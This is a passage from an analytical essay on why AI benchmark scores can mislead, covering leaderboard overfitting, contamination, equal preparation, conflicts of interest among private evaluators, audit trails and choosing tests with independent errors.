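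They demonstrated the problem on stored results from four language model benchmarks. They made thousands of random combinations of two models, each sending some questions to one model and the rest to the other, and used the leaderboard's feedback to merge the promising combinations into a final entry. They counted this entry as a false winner if it came first on the reused questions but not on fresh ones. When the leaderboard reported only new overall records, this happened in 48.5% of trials on average. When it gave task-by-task results for any entry that no earlier one had matched or beaten on every task, the figure rose to 95.2%. On HELM Lite, it rose from 0.8% to 99.2%.

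The attack submitted 32,768 random combinations on three of the benchmarks, which no honest developer would do, and Allouah and Duchi leave open how often ordinary development runs into this problem. Their mechanism, the Frontier Ladder, adds noise to an entry's detailed results and reveals them only if the entry is clearly ahead under some weighting of the criteria. Even with this mechanism, a benchmark with many criteria needs either a much larger test or a limit on the comparisons it supports, and a limit would leave some buyers without the comparison they want.

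All these rules address one error, fitting models to particular test questions through feedback. Roelofs and colleagues found little of it in Kaggle contests. One possible reason, suggested by Blum and Hardt, is that competitors who respond only to clear improvements are in effect already following the Ladder. The rules do not address practice with a test's format.

### New questions and equal preparation

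Regularly replacing the questions is the most direct protection against contamination. In 2023 the programmer Horace He gave GPT-4 some of the easiest problems from Codeforces, a programming contest site. Truong and colleagues recount that it solved all ten problems from before 2021 and none of the ten recent ones. A test made only of recent problems would have exposed this failure immediately. Benchmarks such as LiveBench therefore keep renewing their questions.

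New questions make scores harder to compare over time. If an old model scored 74% on last year's questions and its successor scores 72% on this year's, the successor may still be better. Running the old model on the new questions would show whether it is. If the old model scores 70% on them, the successor is two points ahead. But this costs money, and it's impossible if the developer has withdrawn the old model. An evaluator can keep some old questions as a common reference, but those are the most likely to have leaked.

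Renewing a test also does nothing about practice with its format. Giving every model the same training before the test, as Zhang and colleagues did, reduces the error this practice causes. *Leaderboard Incentives* (Chen, Zhang and Hardt, 2026) shows that it can also change developers' incentives. In the paper's model, developers compete for rank, and each will practise for the test if the higher rank is worth more than the effort needed to overtake the next model. If that is true anywhere on the leaderboard, no stable outcome exists. Once every model has had enough of the same training, extra practice gains too little to be worthwhile. In the only stable outcome, no developer does extra practice and the ranking follows ability.

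Chen and colleagues trained five Qwen2.5 models of different sizes on a common-sense benchmark to see how much extra training one model would need to overtake another. Without equal preparation, 18 extra steps were enough in one case. After every model had trained for 3,000 steps, it would have taken 384,668 more. That figure is extrapolated from curves fitted to only those 3,000 steps, and the models ranged from 0.5 to 14 billion parameters, which made them much easier to separate than the leading models are. Still, the number of extra steps rose so much that even a large error would not change the conclusion that equal preparation makes overtaking harder. The main obstacle to using this method is still access to closed models.

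### Private tests and the companies that run them

Private tests can prevent contamination and training aimed at known tasks, but only while they stay private. To test a model that runs on its developer's servers, the evaluator has to send it the questions, and the developer can record them. Human exams have less of this problem because a student who has taken the American SAT can't remember every question for the next candidate. Truong and colleagues conclude that evaluators have to keep replacing hidden questions and limit how often they use each one. They recommend keeping the questions and answers private while publishing what the test is meant to measure and the evidence that it does, much as the SAT's organisers do.

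When a test is kept secret, outsiders have to trust whoever runs it. In *Peeking Behind Closed Doors*, Bansal and Maini (2025) are concerned about companies that sell training data to developers and also rank those developers' models. Scale AI, for example, listed OpenAI and Cohere as customers while running a private leaderboard that included their models. Such a company has a financial reason to favour its customers. Even if it acts in good faith, the same staff may write the training answers and later mark the test, and they may prefer models that answer the way they would.

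To estimate the effect, Bansal and Maini had GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet stand in for the staff of two competing companies. Each model answered the same 10,000 instructions, and the researchers fine-tuned a separate copy of a Mistral model on each set of answers. The two judges then compared the fine-tuned models on 805 new requests.

| Judge | Preferred the model trained on GPT-4o's answers | Preferred the model trained on Claude's answers |
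|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 50.7% | 49.3% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 39.1% | 60.9% |

On a leaderboard scale like Chatbot Arena's, the model trained on GPT-4o's answers would be 7 points ahead according to one judge and 81 points behind according to the other. This shows that the choice of judge matters, but not which judge was biased. GPT-4o might have been neutral and Claude heavily biased, or each might have favoured the model trained on its own answers. Human staff may also be less consistent in their tastes than a single language model.

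Bansal and Maini want evaluators to declare their financial interests and keep the people who produce training data separate from the people who run the tests. A buyer can go further and use several private tests from organisations with different customers, because relying on a single private suite may remove the error from leaked questions but introduce a bias shared by all its tests.

### Audit trails

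*Stop Over-Trusting AI Coding Leaderboards* (Ganhotra, 2026) proposes a norm of "no leaderboard without an audit trail". Every published score would come with a record of how people checked the benchmark, what they removed, which unstated requirements the tests assume, what the evaluator did about leaks, and how much uncertainty remains. If some tasks are cleaner than the rest, the developer would also report a score on those alone.

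The extra score can change the ranking. Take an invented benchmark of 1,000 tasks, of which an audit finds 300 to be faulty.

| Model | All 1,000 tasks | 700 sound tasks | 300 faulty tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 75% | 80% | 63% |
| B | 72% | 85% | 42% |

Model A leads overall only because it passes more of the faulty tasks, perhaps by remembering the original answers. This calculation requires knowing which tasks are faulty. Ganhotra points out that OpenAI published the overall result of its SWE-bench Pro audit but not its verdict on each task. Developers also report results on tests that outsiders can't check. When OpenAI launched GPT-5.5, it reported a score of 73.1% on an internal coding test but didn't describe how it had built or checked the test.

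An audit trail lets readers correct for some errors and gives evaluators a reason to be careful, though it doesn't remove the errors. Evaluators can provide one without publishing the whole test. *From Code to Playable Systems* (2026), which introduces a benchmark for building computer games, describes a procedure with a hidden grader. The team fixes the written requirements for each task before another person writes the grader. Before release, the team links the task files and the grader version in a single record and repeats every check. Each public file also contains a canary string, a unique marker that developers can search for in their training data.

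### Assembling tests with different errors

Each of these designs leaves some errors in place, so a buyer or regulator still needs several tests that are unlikely to be wrong for the same reason. They can't identify those tests from correlations or effective dimensionality, so checking where each test came from is more useful. The table lists these origins for an invented suite.

| Test | Source of tasks | Author | Grader | Format |
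|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixing bugs | Public code projects | University A | Unit tests | Code |
| Legal knowledge | Public exams | University B | Answer key | Multiple choice |
| Medical knowledge | Public exams | Company C | Answer key | Multiple choice |
| Report writing | Freelance projects | Company D | Model J | Free text |
| Customer advice | Helpdesk records | Company D | Model J | Free text |
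| Honesty | Written for the test | Company D | Model J | Free text |

The six tests cover six subjects, but a model that had learned to write answers that Model J rates highly would do better on half of them. A model trained on multiple-choice questions would do better on both knowledge tests, and its training data probably also includes old exam papers and their answers. If Company D also sells training data, its customers may have an advantage on the last three tests.

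By a rough calculation, this overlap makes the six tests equivalent to about 3.6 independent tests, even with the best weighting. The calculation assumes that all six have errors of the same size, that errors within each group have a correlation of 0.6, and that errors in different groups are unrelated. By the formula for the effective number of tests, the three tests that Model J grades count as 1.36 independent tests, the two exams as 1.25, and the remaining test as 1.

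If the buyer replaces the old honesty test with one that another organisation writes and people mark, so that its errors are unrelated to those of the other tests, the suite is worth 4.5 tests. If the buyer instead keeps the old test and adds more from Company D, that group is worth at most 1.67 tests and the whole suite at most 3.9, however many are added. The figure of 0.6 is invented, and a real buyer would have to guess it or estimate it from tasks with known answers. Even so, replacing a test from the largest group in this way will usually help more than adding to that group.

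Changing a test's format can matter as much as changing its grader. In one comparison in *BenchBrowser*, the models that did best on multiple-choice questions about Hinduism ranked near the bottom when they had to complete passages on the subject. The same study found that programming tests contain far more Python than Go, so a company that writes Go should look at a test's questions before relying on its name.

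The suite also needs at least one measure tied to outcomes, such as the share of a model's reports that staff can send to clients without correcting them. The people who judge the reports shouldn't know which model wrote them or how it scored elsewhere. OpenAI can use past conversations for a similar purpose, as in Deployment Simulation, but most buyers will need a pilot. A small pilot can detect only large differences. If two models each do 100 different tasks and succeed about half the time, the standard error of the difference is about 7 percentage points. Reducing it to 2 points would take 1,250 tasks for each model.

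A buyer that assembles its own suite can't rely on published scores and has to run every candidate itself. Human graders are also less consistent than an answer key, as the maintainers in METR's study showed. Good tasks take a long time to write, and those in the first version of FrontierCode took more than 6,000 hours.

To save money, most companies will have to use public scores to choose two or three finalists and test only those. This can eliminate a model that is good at things the public benchmarks miss, so it's worth including one candidate chosen on a different kind of evidence. Several buyers could also share the cost of a private suite, which would make their results comparable again. But the more buyers rely on the same suite, the more a developer gains by training for it.
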